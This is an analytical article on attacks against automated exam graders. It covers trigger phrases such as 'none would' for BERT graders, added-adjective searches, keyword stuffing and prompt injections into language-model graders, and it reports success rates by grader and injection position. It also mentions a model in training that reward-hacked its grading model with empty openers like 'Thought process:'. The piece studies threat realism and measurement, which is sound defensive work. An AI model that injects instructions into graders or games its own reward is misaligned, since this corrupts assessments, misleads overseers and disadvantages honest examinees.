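# Judging attacks on automated exam graders: feasibility, detectability and the validity of altered answers

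## Automated graders, altered answers and the questions to ask of an attack

An automated grader is software that assigns a label or a score to an examinee's free-text answer. Exam bodies use it because grading by hand is slow and expensive. The Texas Education Agency, which runs the state's school tests, introduced an automated scoring engine for open-ended questions in December 2023, with human graders reviewing a quarter of the scores. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports the agency's estimate that scoring essays by hand would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. An examinee who knows or guesses what the software rewards may try to change a wrong answer until the software accepts it. The seriousness of this threat depends on more than how often such changes succeed.

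Automated graders score both short answers and essays, which are rather different jobs. Filighera (2023), in *Automatic Short Answer Grading Using Neural Models*, describes short answers as running from a phrase to a paragraph and being graded on whether the facts are right and complete, not on how well the examinee writes. Essay scoring gives weight to the writing itself. Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues (2013), in *SemEval-2013 Task 7*, observe that fairly shallow features of a text often suffice for scoring essays, while short answers probably need software that deals with meaning. This difference matters when judging an attack, because padding may improve an essay in some respects, but a short answer that names the wrong cause is wrong however well it is written.

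The value of an undeserved grade depends on the exam. Ohio University's *Assessment Glossary*, which reproduces terms from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, calls a test high-stakes when its results have important, direct consequences for individuals, programs or institutions. A test's stakes depend on how its results are used, not on its questions. The Congressional Research Service's *Basic Concepts and Technical Considerations in Educational Assessment* gives the example of a state exit exam, which is high-stakes if it determines who receives a diploma; a check during the year on whether pupils are on track is not.

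Automated and human graders both make mistakes even when nobody cheats. Texas schools asked for 64,489 rescorings of written reading answers in spring 2026, up from 2,758 two years earlier, and the state raised more than 13,300 reading scores. According to Menchaca, computers had assigned 58% of the scores that went up and human graders the other 42%. Because schools chose which answers to contest, this split doesn't show which kind of grader is more accurate. Appeals like these mostly reveal grades that were too low. Students are unlikely to draw attention to points they should not have received, as Filighera, Ochs and colleagues (2022) point out in *Cheating Automatic Short Answer Grading*, so someone else has to look for those errors.

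### How the software arrives at a grade

A trained classifier learns from answers that people have already labelled and then predicts a label for each new one. Filighera and colleagues attacked two such graders, which they built by training the language models BERT and T5 on graded answers. The models' developers had already trained them on large collections of text. BERT computes a probability for each possible label, and the most probable label becomes the grade. The model can base its predictions on features that are irrelevant to whether an answer is correct. If pupils who punctuate well also tend to know their science, Filighera notes, the model will use punctuation as evidence of correctness.

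Other systems compare a new answer with answers that already have grades. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests one such system, the US National Board of Medical Examiners' ACTA, on 71 questions from an end-of-semester medical exam. A typical question describes a patient with tingling fingers and weakening legs and asks for the diagnosis (Guillain-Barré syndrome). ACTA turns the examinee's reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the closest match among replies scored by human graders, and copies that match's grade if the similarity passes a set threshold. Its grades on honest answers are close to those of human graders, but it is vulnerable to attack because a reply only needs to resemble a correct one to be marked correct.

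The newest approach is to have a general language model grade the answer. The software gives the model a single prompt containing the question, a reference solution, the examinee's answer and sometimes a rubric, meaning the rules and illustrations that a human grader would follow. The model replies with a verdict. *GradingAttack* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests seven open models set up this way. Because the answer is in the same prompt as the grading instructions, it can include an injected instruction that tells the model how to score. *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026) explores this attack.

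These differences in design change which tricks work. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues gave ACTA replies that listed the right diagnosis together with plausible wrong ones, which the exam's rules treat as incorrect. ACTA accepted 43.5% of them, while GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, accepted 1%. With words copied at random from the question, GPT-4 did worse, accepting 11% to ACTA's 6.1%. The GPT-4 figures rest on 100 replies for each trick, so the 1% is a single reply. Still, the reversal is large enough to show that a fooling rate describes one attack on one grader and is weak evidence about a grader of another design. Texas officials, for instance, stress that their engine is not generative AI, so a result from a chatbot can't be assumed to apply to it without a new test.

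### The SciEntsBank answers

Much of the evidence about altered answers comes from a single collection of science answers, SciEntsBank, which Dzikovska and colleagues prepared for a 2013 competition between language-processing systems. It contains more than 10,000 answers, each one or two sentences long, that primary and middle school pupils in the United States gave to 197 questions in 15 areas of science. In the version most relevant here, every answer has one of three labels. "Correct" answers completely paraphrase the reference answer, "contradictory" answers contain something that conflicts with it, and "incorrect" covers all other answers.

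| Part of the data | Correct | Incorrect | Contradictory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training answers | 2,008 | 2,462 | 499 | 4,969 |
| Test: unseen answers | 233 | 249 | 58 | 540 |
| Test: unseen questions | 301 | 368 | 64 | 733 |
| Test: unseen domains | 1,917 | 2,228 | 417 | 4,562 |

The test sets differ in how far they depart from the grader's training data. The "unseen answers" set has new answers to questions in the training data, which is roughly the situation of an exam body that reuses its questions and can train on old scripts. The "unseen questions" set has new questions from areas of science in the training data, as when an exam has new questions each year. The "unseen domains" set covers three science modules that the organisers kept out of the training data entirely.

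The three-label scheme, reduced from an original five, uses "incorrect" both for answers that were partly right but incomplete and for answers that were irrelevant or had no scientific content, such as "I don't know". Of the 2,845 "incorrect" test answers, 1,274 (45%) were partly right. When an attack moves an answer from incorrect to correct, the pupil may therefore have known part of it, and the raw count of such changes overstates the damage to an exam that gives half marks. The data are also tidier than a real exam's, because the organisers removed questions with several unrelated right answers and many that relied on charts.

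### One altered answer in full

Filighera and colleagues took the following case from the unseen answers. The question was: "When a seed germinates, why does the root grow first?"

| | Text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| What the pupil wrote | The root grew because it needs to help the plant stand up. | rejected as incorrect |
| The same answer, altered | The root grew because it immediately needs to help the plant stand up. | accepted as correct |
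| Answer key | The root grows first so the root can take up water for the plant. | |

The pupil gives support as the reason, but the reason in the key is water, and adding one adverb doesn't change that. The adverb does hint at timing, which the question asks about, but a teacher working from the key would have no more reason to accept the second version than the first. It is less clear why the software accepted the second version. When Filighera and colleagues looked at the words that fooled their graders most often, they found that these words usually appeared far more often in correct training answers than in wrong ones, or hardly appeared in the training data at all.

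An altered answer is one that someone has changed to gain an undeserved grade. The research term is adversarial example, usually defined as an input that someone has deliberately modified to fool a model without changing the input's true label. The medical replies above fit this definition only loosely, because the researchers generated them from scratch and there was no honest original to compare them with.

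### What to measure

Filighera and colleagues judge an attack by how successfully it fools the grader, its feasibility, its risk of detection, and the validity of the altered answers. The fooling rate is the share of attacked answers whose grade rises undeservedly. An attack is feasible if an examinee can carry it out within a time limit, perhaps without a computer, and without seeing the grader's inner workings. The risk of detection depends on whether people or software would notice the attack and how hard it would be to prove intent. An altered answer is valid if it was wrong before the change and is still wrong after it.

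Most attack papers report the fooling rate first, probably because software can compute it in minutes. Filighera's experiment shows how misleading this rate can be. It searched for short nonsense phrases that an examinee could add to any answer. For example, putting "none exits" in front of "that it stay the scratch", a wrong answer about the hardness of minerals, got it accepted. With the most effective phrase, one BERT grader accepted 184 of the 368 incorrect answers to unseen questions.

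The grader accepted half of those 368 answers with a phrase attached, but it accepted 100 of them without one, so the attack accounts for a net gain of 84 answers, or 23 percentage points. The search also needed the model's gradients, internal values that indicate how each word pushes the grade up or down, and examinees do not normally have access to them. Anyone who read the script would also notice the phrase. If human graders read a random quarter of all answers and always recognise a nonsense phrase, an examinee who adds one to eight answers has about a 10% chance (0.75⁸) that none of the eight is read. The attack that produced the germination example, which lowered graders' accuracy by 8 to 22 percentage points, only requires the examinee to remember a few ordinary words. It may well be the more serious threat even where its fooling rate is lower.

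Folding several measures into one number is tempting, and Li and colleagues, who also consider the success rate inadequate alone, propose a "camouflage attack score". It multiplies the square root of the success rate by a term that depends on the grader's accuracy after the attack divided by its accuracy before:

score = √(success rate) × 1 / (3.14 × √(r × (1 − r)))

Here r is that accuracy ratio, capped at 0.99. For a given success rate, the score triples as r rises from 0.90 to 0.99. This is intended, because an attack that leaves overall accuracy intact should be harder to spot. But the formula is symmetrical, so an attack that cuts accuracy to a tenth of its former level (r = 0.10) gets the same term as one that preserves nine tenths of it (r = 0.90).

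More fundamentally, overall accuracy has little to do with whether a person would notice an altered answer. If one examinee in a thousand pastes gibberish into an answer, the grader's accuracy across the whole exam barely changes and r stays near 1, but a human grader who opened that script would see the problem at once. The score measures a real property, but researchers still need to show altered answers to people to find out whether they would notice.

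### Two kinds of validity, and naturalness against suspicion

An altered answer has sample validity if it still deserves the grade of the original. "Validity" has another meaning in educational testing. Test validity, in the definition that Ohio University reproduces, is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of an exam's scores for a particular use, such as reading a pass as proof that a student knows enough medicine to continue.

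The altered germination answer is a valid attack sample because it is still wrong, and for the same reason its mark overstates what the pupil knows. If the extra word had made the answer right, the mark would be fair and the sample would be invalid as an attack. Testing specialists use the term construct-irrelevant variance for differences in scores that come from something other than the knowledge the exam is meant to measure, such as familiarity with a grader's weak spots. The damage to the exam depends on how many examinees exploit those weak spots and on what the scores are used to decide.

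Sample validity cannot be assumed. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues generated about 15,800 gaming replies and counted every one as incorrect, although three matched real correct answers word for word. Three matches are harmless in a set that large, but the same assumption could distort the result if there were only a few dozen altered answers or if the originals were already half right. Filighera and colleagues asked human graders to rate correctness for this reason.

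They also asked for two similar-sounding ratings. Naturalness is how likely it seems, judging by form alone, that a person wrote the text. Suspicion is how strongly a human grader believes that the examinee is trying to cheat the automated grader. "That it stay the scratch" is an honest answer from a child but scores badly on naturalness. A smooth sentence can score well on naturalness and still make a grader suspicious, for instance when the same odd adjective appears in six answers in a row. In the study by Filighera and colleagues, the inserted words made answers seem less natural but did not measurably raise suspicion.

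## Whether a real examinee could carry out the attack

Researchers usually attack a grader that runs on their own computers. They can submit an answer thousands of times, read the model's internal values and rewrite any part of its input, whereas an examinee can only type an answer within a time limit. To judge whether an attack is feasible, an assessor compares what the attack requires with what examinees can do at that exam.

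### A feasibility checklist

When Filighera and colleagues designed their adjective and adverb attack, they ruled out anything a typical student could not do. *Important You should give me full credits!* adds limits that apply to language-model graders. Together, the two studies suggest seven conditions to check.

| Condition | What to establish | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Access before the exam | Do examinees use the same grader for homework or practice? | Searching for words that fool this grader |
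| Type of feedback | Do they see a label, a score or the grader's probabilities? | Methods that follow small changes in probability |
| Number of queries | How many answers can they submit, and how fast? | Trying hundreds of versions |
| Knowledge of the questions | Are the questions new or reused? | Changes tailored to one particular answer |
| Skill under time pressure | Can they do it from memory in a few minutes? | Anything that needs a program during the exam |
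| Room in the answer box | What is the character limit? | Long series of made-up examples |
| Control over the answer field only | What comes before and after the answer in the grader's input? | Text at the end of the whole grading prompt |

An examinee may be able to carry out an attack even if one step is hard, provided that somebody can do that step before the exam. For example, finding a nonsense phrase such as "none exits" takes programming skill, but an examinee only has to remember the phrase to use it. The examinee can prepare it before seeing the questions because it is a universal alteration, meaning a word, phrase or instruction that should work on any answer.

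Filighera and colleagues assume that students can get labels from the grader before the exam, because instant, unlimited feedback is one of the main attractions of automated grading. This is plausible for a university course that uses the same software to mark weekly assignments, but much less so for a state test whose software pupils may never use outside the exam.

A case from outside the laboratory shows that an attack can succeed with little access to the grader. In 2020 a twelve-year-old in Los Angeles got 50% for his first history assignment on Edgenuity, a remote-learning platform. Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades* reports that the mark arrived less than a second after he submitted his answers, and his mother realised that software had graded them. According to The Independent, she then worked out by trial and error that the software rewarded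 two full sentences followed by a jumble of relevant keywords. Her son got 100% on every assignment after that. The family saw only the scores, but they got them immediately, and the same grader marked one assignment after another.

### The cost of searching for words

Many published attacks tailor their changes to one finished answer. TextFooler, which Filighera and colleagues used for comparison, deletes words one at a time to see how the grader's probabilities change, then replaces the influential words with synonyms. Examinees rarely see these probabilities. They would also have to run the program during the exam or know in advance exactly what they were going to write, and a student who knew the question in advance could more easily look up the right answer.

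The attack with adjectives and adverbs needs only labels. Its search tries common adjectives before every noun and pronoun, and common adverbs before every verb, and records which versions the grader accepts. The germination answer, "The root grew because it needs to help the plant stand up", has three places for an adjective (before "root", "it" and "plant") and four for an adverb (before "grew", "needs", "help" and "stand"). With 100 candidate words for each place, the count is:

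7 places × 100 words = 700 versions

Filighera and colleagues describe their list as "the 100 most frequent adjectives and adverbs", which could mean 100 of each or 100 in total. If it means 100 in total, there are between 300 and 400 versions to try rather than 700. A program can easily try either number, and the search through all the unseen answers took 13 minutes on their BERT grader. A person submitting one version a minute would need nearly 12 hours to try 700.

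Most of that effort would be wasted. The search found 1,137 successful versions, but they came from only 26 of the 208 wrong answers that the BERT grader had correctly rejected in that test set. The germination answer, at 12 words, is about average in length. If the other answers have a similar number of places, the search tried roughly 146,000 versions, and about one in 130 worked.

A more sensible approach for an examinee is to find a few effective words beforehand and memorise them, which easily passes most of the checklist. But the published losses of 8 to 22 percentage points come from counting an attack as successful if any one of several hundred versions of an answer fools the grader. An examinee submits only one version and can't know which word will work or where to put it. Filighera and colleagues don't report the success rate for memorised words, but it can't be higher than the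 published rate and is probably a good deal lower.

### Prepared phrases and the value of secrecy

The search for nonsense phrases needs the grading model's gradients, which an exam body can keep secret. An attacker could instead search on a substitute model and hope that the phrases also fool the real grader. In *Fooling Automatic Short Answer Grading Systems*, Filighera, Steuer and Rensing (2020) tested this in two ways.

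They began by attacking a BERT grader trained on SciEntsBank with phrases chosen using a different dataset. They tried a few thousand phrases on 1,227 wrong answers from Beetle, a separate collection about electricity, and carried the best 20 over to SciEntsBank, where several made the grader accept more wrong answers than before. So an attacker may not need the exam body's own scripts, although this search still used the gradients of the grader under attack.

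To test whether an attacker could also do without the target model, the researchers took phrases found on one BERT grader (Model 8) and tried them on another (Model 4). Some worked even better on Model 4, including the one that got half of the incorrect answers to unseen questions accepted. The paper concludes that keeping models or data secret does not stop the attack, because the phrases transfer.

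That conclusion goes too far. The two graders have the same design and training data, and differ only in the random elements of training. More importantly, the researchers found the best phrases for Model 4 by testing them on Model 4, which an outsider could not do. An attacker who knew only Model 8 would have picked the phrases that did best on Model 8, including "none would". In the unseen domains, that phrase raised the number of wrong answers Model 8 accepted from 491 to 810 out of 2,228, but lowered the number Model 4 accepted from 646 to 495. An examinee who relied on it would have done worse than one who didn't cheat. Another phrase, "none else", worked on both graders, but the attacker could not have known which of the two phrases would work on the real grader without testing them on it.

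Evidence from language models is also mixed. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) reports how phrases found by searching on a small model, FlanT5-xl, affected larger models that were scoring texts. The phrases transferred very well on one set of texts and unevenly on another, and less well when the larger models scored overall quality. GPT-3.5 was more susceptible to the shorter phrases, possibly because longer ones fit the quirks of the small model too closely. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes a comparison in which strings optimised with one model's gradients failed on every other model.

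Some fixed replies need no search. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) noticed by accident that a language model they were training had stopped solving problems and begun submitting empty openers such as "Thought process:", which the grading model accepted. They then tried ten such replies on a range of graders. On one set of questions, Llama-3-70B accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 73% of the time, while Claude 4 accepted it only 0.5% of the time. An examinee could memorise the phrase in seconds, but whether it was worth using would depend almost entirely on which model was grading.

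Secrecy therefore has some value, mainly because it stops attackers from checking their guesses. It works best with a limit on queries. Filighera and colleagues recommended both in 2022, but warned that students also need to understand how they got their grades. But once one person has found a phrase that works on the real grader, everyone else can use it without any skill. Retraining the grader before each exam might stop known phrases from working, given how differently Models 4 and 8 reacted, though phrases like "none else" could survive. The 2020 study didn't test retraining as a defence.

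### What students find for themselves

None of this shows that students would find a weakness without a search program. In *Fooling it* (2020), Filighera, Steuer and Rensing asked the 24 students of a university course on educational technology to look for one. The students knew that the grader was based on BERT, and they had one week to test answers on a web page that returned only the label for each. They could earn bonus points by reporting their five most interesting examples. Fourteen of them reported back, and the class submitted 620 answers. The researchers excluded one of these, an attempt to run code on the server, from the analysis.

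The grader accepted 44 of the 328 incorrect answers, or 13.4%. Filighera and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on what students can do, because students typically stopped submitting wrong answers once they had a reliable trick. However, this rate is a poor measure of cheating, because the two best graders from the same group's earlier work accepted 12% and 18% of pupils' honest wrong answers to familiar questions.

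The students' observations are better evidence. Six of the fourteen reported that the grader responded to keywords regardless of how they fitted together. On the germination question it accepted "Because Chewbacca eats plant water." Four found that small, often nonsensical changes could reverse the label, and three found that the grader failed to account for negation. One student got a rejected answer accepted by putting "None exists" in front of it. The gradient search had produced almost the same phrase, but the students were at the same university as the researchers, and the paper doesn't say whether this student had heard of the earlier result.

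Eight students complained because the grader had rejected half of their correct answers. Such errors give even honest students a reason to experiment with their wording.

These were adults with an interest in educational software, and they had a week. Still, the family in Los Angeles found the keyword trick with no technical knowledge, so many examinees who get regular feedback could probably find it too.

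Students may be willing to attack a grader without being able to do it. *Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator* (Chiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a course at National Taiwan University with 1,028 students, in which GPT-4 graded over half of the assignments. In the end-of-term survey, 47% of students said they had tried to manipulate the grader. The students had nearly every advantage on the checklist: the full grading prompt, a written evaluation of each submission, and about 80 submissions for a two-week assignment, with a choice of which result to hand in. Even so, submitting 700 versions of one answer would have used up the allowance for almost nine assignments.

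The 47% reflects what students do when trying carries no penalty, and it would poorly predict what they would do in an exam with one submission and no feedback. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that students in a bioinformatics course may have held back because they knew that human teaching assistants could read their work. This is a reasonable guess about their motives.

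### Injected instructions under exam conditions

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *Important You should give me full credits!*, from June 2026, sets out a strict one for language-model graders. The examinee submits each answer once and sees only the final score. They don't know which model is grading, what its instructions are or what the rubric contains. They haven't seen the questions either, so they must use the same attack text for all of them.

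The study compares three ways to produce such a text. The simplest is to write an instruction by hand, without feedback. Another is automatic refinement, in which a second language model proposes an instruction, the grader scores 20 practice answers with the instruction attached, and the program keeps the instruction if the average score has risen. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds. The third way is to put 32 made-up grading examples, all awarding full marks, in front of the answer so that the grader follows the pattern.

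Refinement was weaker and less consistent than writing attacks by hand. The method comes from work on chatbots, whose written replies give clues about why an attempt failed. A score gives no such clues, so the second model had little to learn from. Refinement also fits the threat model poorly, because it requires many scored submissions from an examinee who is assumed to submit only once. The study used separate practice questions to avoid this problem, but that helps only if examinees can practise on the same grader or a similar one.

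Exam bodies can make an attack harder to refine by returning only a score, but a handwritten instruction doesn't need feedback. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) describes a small test of one fixed instruction on 100 ninth-grade essays graded by GPT-4.1. Scores rose by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, and every essay gained at least 2 points. The grading prompt was simple and had no protection, so the result applies to a careless set-up. But the attack required no practice or knowledge of the topic, and almost no time.

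A character limit on answers would block the long attack in the form that the researchers tested, but not the short instructions. Texas state tests provide realistic limits, although the state's own grader isn't generative AI. ESC Region 9's *Region 9 State Assessment*, a page for testing coordinators, gives limits of 475 characters for a short answer and 2,300 for an extended one. The five handwritten instructions in the 2026 study run from about 55 to 140 characters and would fit within either limit. The long attack, the strongest of the three overall, uses 32 made-up grading examples. The one example that the study prints is about 600 characters long, which already exceeds the short-answer limit. If the others are similar, all 32 come to nearly 20,000 characters, more than eight times the extended-answer limit.

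### When a threat model assumes too much

*Important You should give me full credits!* criticises the earlier GradingAttack study by Li and colleagues for assuming that attackers can tailor an attack to each question. This is fair for one of the study's two main attacks, which uses the grader's gradients to optimise a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) over up to 500 rounds. It doesn't apply to the other, because anyone could memorise the fixed sentence it uses, which tells the grader to play a game in which the answer is correct.

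The problem with the fixed sentence is its placement. Li and colleagues compared six positions, using mathematics problems from the 2023 Chinese college entrance exam. Language models acting as students wrote the answers.

| Position of the added sentence | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Before the student's answer | 14.8% |
| Before and after the student's answer | 20.6% |
| After the student's answer | 29.5% |
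| Start of the whole grading prompt | 18.9% |
| Start and end of the whole grading prompt | 49.0% |
| End of the whole grading prompt | 49.3% |

An examinee controls the answer field, so only the top three rows apply, where the attack succeeds between 15% and 30% of the time. For the strongest attack, Li and colleagues recommend the end of the whole prompt, and their main result for one grader, Llama-3.1-8B, is the same 49.3%. The headline figures therefore seem to apply to an attacker who can write after the exam body's own text. For an ordinary examinee, 49.3% overstates the success rate by a factor of at least 1.7.

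The gap could close if the exam body's template put the student's answer last, because the examinee's text would then be at the end of the prompt. In the Taiwanese course, only one sentence followed the essay, telling the grader to ignore any changes to the criteria. An assessor should therefore ask to see the template before deciding which success rate applies. The template in the June 2026 study puts the answer in the middle, before the reference answer and the rubric, but handwritten instructions still raised scores on four of the five graders.

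## Counting how often the grader is fooled

An attack that an examinee could carry out may still rarely work. Researchers measure how often an attack works with the fooling rate, but they differ on which answers to include and what counts as a rise, and these choices can change the rate severalfold. The 2022 adjective and adverb attack is a useful historical example because Filighera and colleagues published enough figures to recalculate the rate under different rules.

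### Which answers to include

The BERT grader correctly labelled 208 of the 249 incorrect answers in SciEntsBank's "unseen answers" set. The search for effective words started from those 208 and left out the 41 that the grader had already got wrong. This is sensible because an examinee gains nothing by altering an answer that the grader would have accepted anyway, and counting it as a success would credit the attack with the grader's ordinary mistakes.

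The search got 26 of the 208 answers accepted, which gives a different rate for each possible denominator.

| What the rate is a share of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All versions tried (estimated) | 1,137 of 146,000 | 0.8% |
| All answers in the test set | 26 of 540 | 4.8% |
| All incorrect answers | 26 of 249 | 10.4% |
| Incorrect answers that the grader had rejected | 26 of 208 | 12.5% |

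The published "accuracy" fell from 0.835 to 0.731, a loss of 0.104. Accuracy normally means the share of all answers that a grader labels correctly, but 26 new errors among 540 answers would lower that by only 0.048. Dividing 26 by 0.104 gives 250, which suggests that the researchers measured accuracy on the incorrect answers alone. The other test sets confirm this. For unseen questions, dividing 61 changed answers by a loss of 0.166 gives about 367, and the set has 368 incorrect answers. For unseen domains, the same calculation gives about 2,235, and the set has 2,228. The figures fit equally well for the paper's other grader, T5, and for the rival attack TextFooler.

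The figure of 0.731 leaves out correct answers and those labelled "contradictory", so it is not comparable with the overall accuracy that an exam body might quote for its own grader. The attack can be fairly summarised by either 10.4%, which is the rise in errors among all incorrect answers, or 12.5%, which is the chance that a rejected answer is accepted after the search, provided that the assessor says which one it is.

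### Count answers, not versions

The 26 affected answers had an average of 44 successful versions each, but an examinee can submit only one version of an answer, so the others give no further benefit. Counting versions can also rank graders incorrectly. On the unseen answers, the search found more than twice as many successful versions for BERT as for T5, but it fooled T5 on more answers.

| Test set | Grader | Attack | Successful versions | Answers affected | Loss on incorrect answers |
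|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen answers | BERT | TextFooler | 87 | 21 | 8.4 points |
| Unseen answers | BERT | Added words | 1,137 | 26 | 10.4 points |
| Unseen answers | T5 | Added words | 534 | 41 | 16.4 points |
| Unseen questions | BERT | TextFooler | 148 | 47 | 12.8 points |
| Unseen questions | BERT | Added words | 1,941 | 61 | 16.6 points |
| Unseen questions | T5 | Added words | 2,930 | 77 | 20.9 points |
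| Unseen domains | BERT | TextFooler | 1,237 | 331 | 14.9 points |
| Unseen domains | BERT | Added words | 19,481 | 342 | 15.3 points |
| Unseen domains | T5 | Added words | 13,652 | 379 | 17.0 points |

The added words look 13 to 16 times as effective as TextFooler when versions are counted, but they are ahead by only 5, 14 and 11 answers on the three test sets. TextFooler did better by 2.9 to 8.1 points on tasks other than grading, such as recognising paraphrases. The two attacks seem about equally effective on school answers, which is still notable for the added words because their search uses only the grader's labels.

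The table also shows that added words on school answers cause a loss of 10.4 to 20.9 points, which corrects a figure often quoted for this attack. Filighera and colleagues give the loss as 10 to 22 points in their abstract and 8 to 22 in their results, but the 8 seems to come from TextFooler and the 22 comes from a paraphrase task.

### One word chosen in advance

Even these figures overstate how often an examinee who has memorised one word could fool the grader, because the search tries all the words on each answer. Suppose that "higher" works only on one answer, "complete" only on another and "final" only on a third. The search fools the grader on all three answers, but an examinee who had memorised one of these words would fool it on just one, and only by putting the word in the right place.

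All three are among the ten adjectives that fooled BERT most often on the unseen answers. The researchers ranked the words by how often they succeeded and suggested that students could use the best ones in an exam, but they don't report trying the top words on answers not used in the ranking. They could test this simply by choosing the words on one half of the answers, fixing a rule for where to put them, and measuring the result on the other half.

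The published counts only place the success rate for a well-chosen word between about 1%, the rate for a random version, and 12.5%, the rate when every version is tried. Filighera and colleagues cite earlier work on other language tasks, in which general rewriting rules changed the label of only 1% to 4% of texts. Those rules also had to preserve the meaning, a stricter requirement than keeping a wrong answer wrong.

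The nonsense phrases from 2020 came closer to being properly tested, because Filighera and colleagues chose 20 of them using the separate Beetle answers. But the published winners are the best of those 20 on the test answers, so their results somewhat overstate how well they work. The overstatement may be small, since "none elsewhere" was first on unseen domains and not far behind on the other two parts.

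### Count only changes to "correct"

SciEntsBank's third label, "contradictory", can also distort the count. When the grader moves a wrong answer from "incorrect" to "contradictory", its accuracy falls, but the examinee gains nothing. The 2020 results for the 249 incorrect unseen answers show how much difference this makes.

| Phrase in front of the answer | Labelled incorrect | Labelled contradictory | Accepted as correct |
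|---|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 211 | 7 | 31 |
| "none varies" | 177 | 19 | 53 |
| "none would" | 104 | 92 | 53 |

Both phrases got 22 more answers accepted, a gain of 8.8 percentage points. Yet "none varies" lowered accuracy on these answers by 14 points and "none would" lowered it by 43. Ranking the phrases by lost accuracy would make the second seem three times as dangerous, although both help a cheat equally. Filighera and colleagues saw this problem and reported the number of accepted answers alongside the accuracy.

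The same problem arises with language-model graders. Li and colleagues define success as the share of responses that give the grade the attacker wanted. Their attacks can aim for either acceptance or rejection, so a right answer that the grader now rejects may count as a success. On a set of Chinese primary school mathematics problems, their optimised string had a success rate of just over 35%, while the share of wrong answers accepted rose by just over 15 percentage points. They recommend attacking in both directions because the errors partly cancel out and overall accuracy changes less. That might suit someone sabotaging an exam, but an examinee has no reason to get right answers marked wrong.

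### What a trigger phrase is worth in an exam

The 2020 paper turns its fooling rates into an exam result. With "none would" in front of every answer, one grader (Model 8) accepted 37.5% of the incorrect answers to unseen questions. Filighera and colleagues conclude that a student then needs to answer only 20% of the questions correctly to pass an exam with a pass mark of 50%. If *k* is the share of questions the examinee can answer and *p* is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, the calculation is:

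expected score = k + (1 − k) × p

With k = 0.20 and p = 0.375, this gives 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.375 = 0.50. But the grader also accepted 27.4% of these wrong answers without the phrase, so an honest examinee needs to know only 31% to reach 0.50. The grader's ordinary errors therefore lower the knowledge needed from 50% to 31%, and the phrase lowers it another 11 points, to 20%.

| Grader and test set | Phrase | Wrong answers accepted | Knowledge needed to expect a score of 50% |
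|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect grader | None | 0% | 50% |
| Model 8, unseen answers | None | 12.4% | 43% |
| Model 8, unseen answers | "none would" | 21.3% | 36% |
| Model 8, unseen questions | None | 27.4% | 31% |
| Model 8, unseen questions | "none would" | 37.5% | 20% |
| Model 4, unseen questions | None | 27.2% | 31% |
| Model 4, unseen questions | "nowhere changes" | 50.0% | 0% |

The calculation assumes that every question is worth one mark, with no half marks, and that examinees make a real attempt at the questions they can't answer. According to the paper, many of the newly accepted answers showed at least a vague familiarity with the topic, so the phrase would probably help a blank or random reply less. The calculation also uses only the rate for "incorrect" answers, and the grader may treat "contradictory" ones differently.

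The least safe assumption is that the grader accepts every right answer, with or without the phrase. Examinees don't know for certain which of their answers are wrong, so they would add the phrase to right answers too, and the grader might reject some of them as a result. Filighera and colleagues listed this kind of side effect as future work in 2022. If the grader rejected 15% of right answers both with and without the phrase, an examinee would need to know 26% of the answers when using the phrase and 39% when not using it.

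An expected score of 50% also does not guarantee a pass when the pass mark is 50%. If an examinee knows four of the 20 answers on an exam, the grader should accept six of the other 16 on average with the phrase "none would", for a total of ten, but it might accept four or eight. If the grader accepts or rejects each answer independently, the examinee has a 59% chance of passing with the phrase and a 26% chance without it.

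For Model 4, the paper says that students could pass by adding "nowhere changes" without answering a single question correctly. On the same assumptions, an examinee who knew nothing would pass the 20-question exam 59% of the time with the phrase and about 2% of the time without it. That is a large effect, but it does not make the phrase a reliable way to pass. The real chance could be higher or lower, because a phrase that fails on one question may well fail on similar ones.

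### Current results for language-model graders

The trigger phrases and added words date from a time when graders were small trained classifiers. The best current evidence is *Important You should give me full credits!*, whose threat model gives the examinee one submission and no knowledge of the questions. The study used 30 questions on artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student answers to each. Scores ran from 0 to 3 or from 0 to 4, so the researchers needed measures that work for scores as well as labels. They used two:

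success rate = attacks that raise the score ÷ all attacks attempted

average gain = mean of (score with the attack − score without it) ÷ the question's score range

The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, which avoids counting only the best of several hundred versions. The average gain is essentially the "normalized score gain" that *Fooling LLM graders into giving better grades* (Yamamura and Ganguli, 2024) used for an earlier attack on essay graders.

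The mean success rate across all graders, attacks and subjects was 56.9%, but rates differed greatly between graders, as the results for the handwritten instructions show. Each range covers the study's four sets of questions.

| Grader | Success rate | Average gain as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 40% to 83% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 84% to 91% | 20% to 76% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 64% to 99% | 12% to 43% |
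| Qwen3-4B | 39% to 92% | 11% to 34% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 0.5% to 9% | −6.5% to +2% |

For Claude, the instructions had almost no effect or lowered the examinee's marks. The success rate counts only rises, so it leaves out these losses and doesn't show how large the rises are. Both are reasons to report the average gain as well. Gemini raised its score for 84% of the answers about artificial intelligence and 87% of those about earth science, but the average gain was 20% of the scale for the first group and 76% for the second.

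The success rate also depends on the type of attack. Claude resisted the handwritten and automatically refined instructions, but the long series of made-up grading examples raised its scores for 53% of the answers about artificial intelligence and 72% of the essays. If an exam body blocked such long answers with a character limit, attacks on Claude would succeed much less often. The limit wouldn't protect Llama, because the short instructions worked on it every time.

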